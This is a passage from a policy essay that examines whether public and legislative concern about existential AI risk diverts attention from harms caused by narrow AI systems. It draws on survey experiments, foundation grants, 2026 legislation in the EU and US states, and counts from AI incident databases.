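The experiments recorded people's answers right after they read five headlines, whereas the distraction argument is about years of news coverage. The participants came from a website that pays people to answer surveys. Hoes and Gilardi balanced the sample by gender and political views, but people who sign up for such a site may know more about AI than most people.

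A larger problem is that participants don't have to choose between risks when they rate them. A participant can give nine out of ten to both biased hiring and human extinction, but a legislative committee with 20 days for hearings has to divide those days between topics. If it moves five days from hiring software to frontier models, it may do less about hiring software even though voters are as worried about it as before. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also says that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

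*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025 about 18 messages on the dangers of AI, three on each of six themes. Each question showed four messages and forced respondents to choose the most and least compelling. Everyone answered 15 questions, so a typical respondent saw each message three or four times.

Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk did worst overall and were last or second to last in most demographic groups. However, three messages per theme is a small sample, and one odd message can lower a theme's score. Mental health scored badly largely because of a single message about AI as a therapist. The survey also took place almost a year before the alarm of September 2026, which may have changed how people react to messages about extinction.

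Trippenbach and colleagues are campaigners, and two of them work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI. They believe the risk of extinction is real, and they recommend talking about jobs and children because these subjects are more likely to make people demand regulation. In this case, concern about advanced AI leads campaigners to talk more about present harms. That might not help people whom narrow systems have harmed, because people angry about jobs could end up supporting a law on frontier models that does nothing about hiring software.

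None of the survey's six themes covered welfare checks, credit scores or medical software. Inequality came closest, and it was among the three weakest. Biased narrow systems may therefore get little political attention because few people find the subject compelling, whether or not anyone is discussing extinction. The present harms that did well, such as chatbots that endanger children, come largely from general-purpose models.

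### Money and political alliances

Evidence about institutions is thinner. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2023 analysis in which Grunewald found that interest in AI ethics, measured by Google searches, had grown or held steady while concern about existential risk rose. Funders also continued to support organisations that work on present harms. In August 2023, for example, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, roughly four times as much per year as its 2021 grant of $570,000 over five years.

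This makes a sudden loss of funding unlikely, but it doesn't show how much these organisations would have received otherwise. Foundations often take months to approve a grant, so some grants decided in August 2023 may have been under consideration before that spring's public warnings about extinction. Search data are also a poor guide to what legislators do, because someone who searches for "algorithmic bias" may be a student.

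People worried about AI safety and people worried about AI ethics have sometimes helped each other. Arvind Narayanan, whose case for resilience appeared earlier, once accepted the distraction argument but has since said publicly that he was wrong. He points to President Biden's executive order on AI, on which both groups made progress despite their reluctance to work together. The order dealt with bias, fraud and job losses as well as dangerous capabilities. President Trump revoked it in 2025, which was a loss for both groups.

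According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the UK House of Lords said that fears that AI threatens human existence were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, such as cyberattacks, terrorist content, disinformation and child abuse material. Most of these problems involve generated content or computer security, so even politicians who put present harms first may give little thought to narrow systems such as credit scoring.

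### The legislative record in 2026

Recent legislation is the strongest evidence that concern about advanced AI draws attention from narrow systems. In 2026 the EU postponed its requirements for high-risk systems, and Colorado repealed its requirement to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Meanwhile, California's law on frontier models came into force, New York amended its own, and Illinois passed one. The EU also began enforcing its rules on general-purpose models.

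If concern about advanced AI caused the retreat on narrow systems, there should be signs that legislators or officials set aside work on narrow systems to deal with advanced AI. In one possible example, the European Commission published its guidelines on general-purpose models in 2025, while its guidelines on high-risk systems were still a draft in May 2026. But the duties for general-purpose models began a year earlier, so officials had to finish those guidelines first.

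The lack of finished standards explains most of the EU's delay. Providers of general-purpose models, by contrast, already had the Commission's guidelines and a code of practice. More people might have finished the standards sooner, but that doesn't mean the people needed had gone to work on frontier models instead.

Compliance costs seem more important in Colorado, where businesses had complained about the law for two years. A law on hiring and lending affects employers and banks in every legislator's district, while a frontier law affects a handful of large companies, few of them local. Suppose compliance costs $20,000 for each of 10,000 employers and $5 million for each of ten frontier developers. The employers would pay $200 million in total and the developers $50 million, and the hiring law would affect a thousand times as many companies that could complain.

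If compliance costs strongly affect which AI rules survive, lawmakers should reject expensive duties and keep cheap ones, both for narrow systems and for advanced AI. This is roughly what happened. Colorado dropped its requirement for risk-management programmes but still requires notices and explanations. In California, Governor Newsom vetoed the demanding Senate Bill 1047, partly because it might burden the state's AI companies, and later signed the lighter Senate Bill 53. The proposed federal ban on superintelligence would cost developers far more than either bill and has little chance of passing.

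Lawsuits are a weaker explanation. xAI's case has delayed enforcement in Colorado and may have encouraged legislators to compromise. But Governor Polis asked for changes when he signed the original bill in 2024, so the pressure to rewrite it predates the case.

Those laws are also easier to write because there are few frontier developers. Legislators can set compute and revenue thresholds and know roughly which companies they will cover. They can then copy one another's laws. NBC 5 Chicago's *New Illinois law aims to prevent AI catastrophes before they happen* notes that the Illinois act, which takes effect in January 2027, has provisions that mirror those of California and New York. Colorado, by contrast, is still working out how much a score must influence a decision for its law to apply.

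These explanations account for the retreat on narrow systems without assuming that concern about advanced AI drew attention away from them. That concern probably helps explain why the frontier laws moved forward, since legislators would have had little reason to write them otherwise. But a new law on one subject is not evidence that it displaced a law on another. Institutional records would provide better evidence if they showed, for example, that a committee dropped a bill on narrow systems for lack of time, or that an agency moved staff from bias testing to frontier models.

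### Two laws that don't fit the pattern

In 2026 California also limited employers' power to fire workers on the basis of AI alone. Having one of the country's first frontier AI laws did not stop the state from regulating an ordinary workplace decision.

The EU regulation that postponed the high-risk duties also banned the use of AI to generate intimate images of people without their consent, so lawmakers were evidently still willing to act on a present harm. The ban is weaker evidence of attention to narrow systems, however, because people can make such images with general-purpose image generators as well as with purpose-built apps. A ban also needs less technical groundwork than a rule on representative training data, because nobody has to set an acceptable error rate.

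Elsewhere, legislators have hardly begun to regulate the developers of advanced models. Schwab and colleagues found that binding duties in the jurisdictions they studied fall mainly on companies that buy or use AI, on online platforms, and on firms that regulators already supervised for other reasons. Four in five of the public bodies involved had mandates that predate general-purpose AI as a legal category. With so few laws aimed at advanced models, it is hard to blame them for weak rules on narrow systems in these places. But because Schwab and colleagues collected only measures relevant to general-purpose AI, their data can't show whether governments were neglecting narrow systems for some other reason.

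### Can incident counts settle the priorities?

A regulator might try to avoid this argument by putting its staff where it counts the most harms, but Schwab and colleagues warn that neither of two existing counts gives a complete picture. They cite figures from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, which recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, an increase of 55%. A separate monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, shows an even sharper rise in reports since January 2025.

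Some of the rise may be real, since more people use AI every year, and some may come from journalists paying more attention to it. The count also depends heavily on whether victims notice the harm. A person who finds a fake video of themselves knows something has happened, while an applicant rejected by software usually does not. If reporters picked up 1% of 10,000 wrongful rejections and 40% of 500 harmful fake videos in a year, the database would hold 100 rejections and 200 videos, making the rarer harm look twice as common.

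Incidents also differ in how much harm they do. The Dutch authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, yet a database might record the whole scandal as one incident, the same as a chatbot's offensive reply. Counting the people harmed would help, but reports often don't give that number, and the count would treat losing a home the same as reading an insult.

The annual totals don't separate narrow systems from general-purpose ones, and would be hard to divide afterwards. A news story may report that "an algorithm" refused somebody a loan without saying whether it was a regression formula or a language model. Even with that information, researchers would disagree about how to classify a general-purpose model that a company had retrained for one task. They could start by recording each product's task and underlying model separately, so that they could count each case either way. The totals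 would still omit faults like the one in the hospital algorithm until somebody found them.
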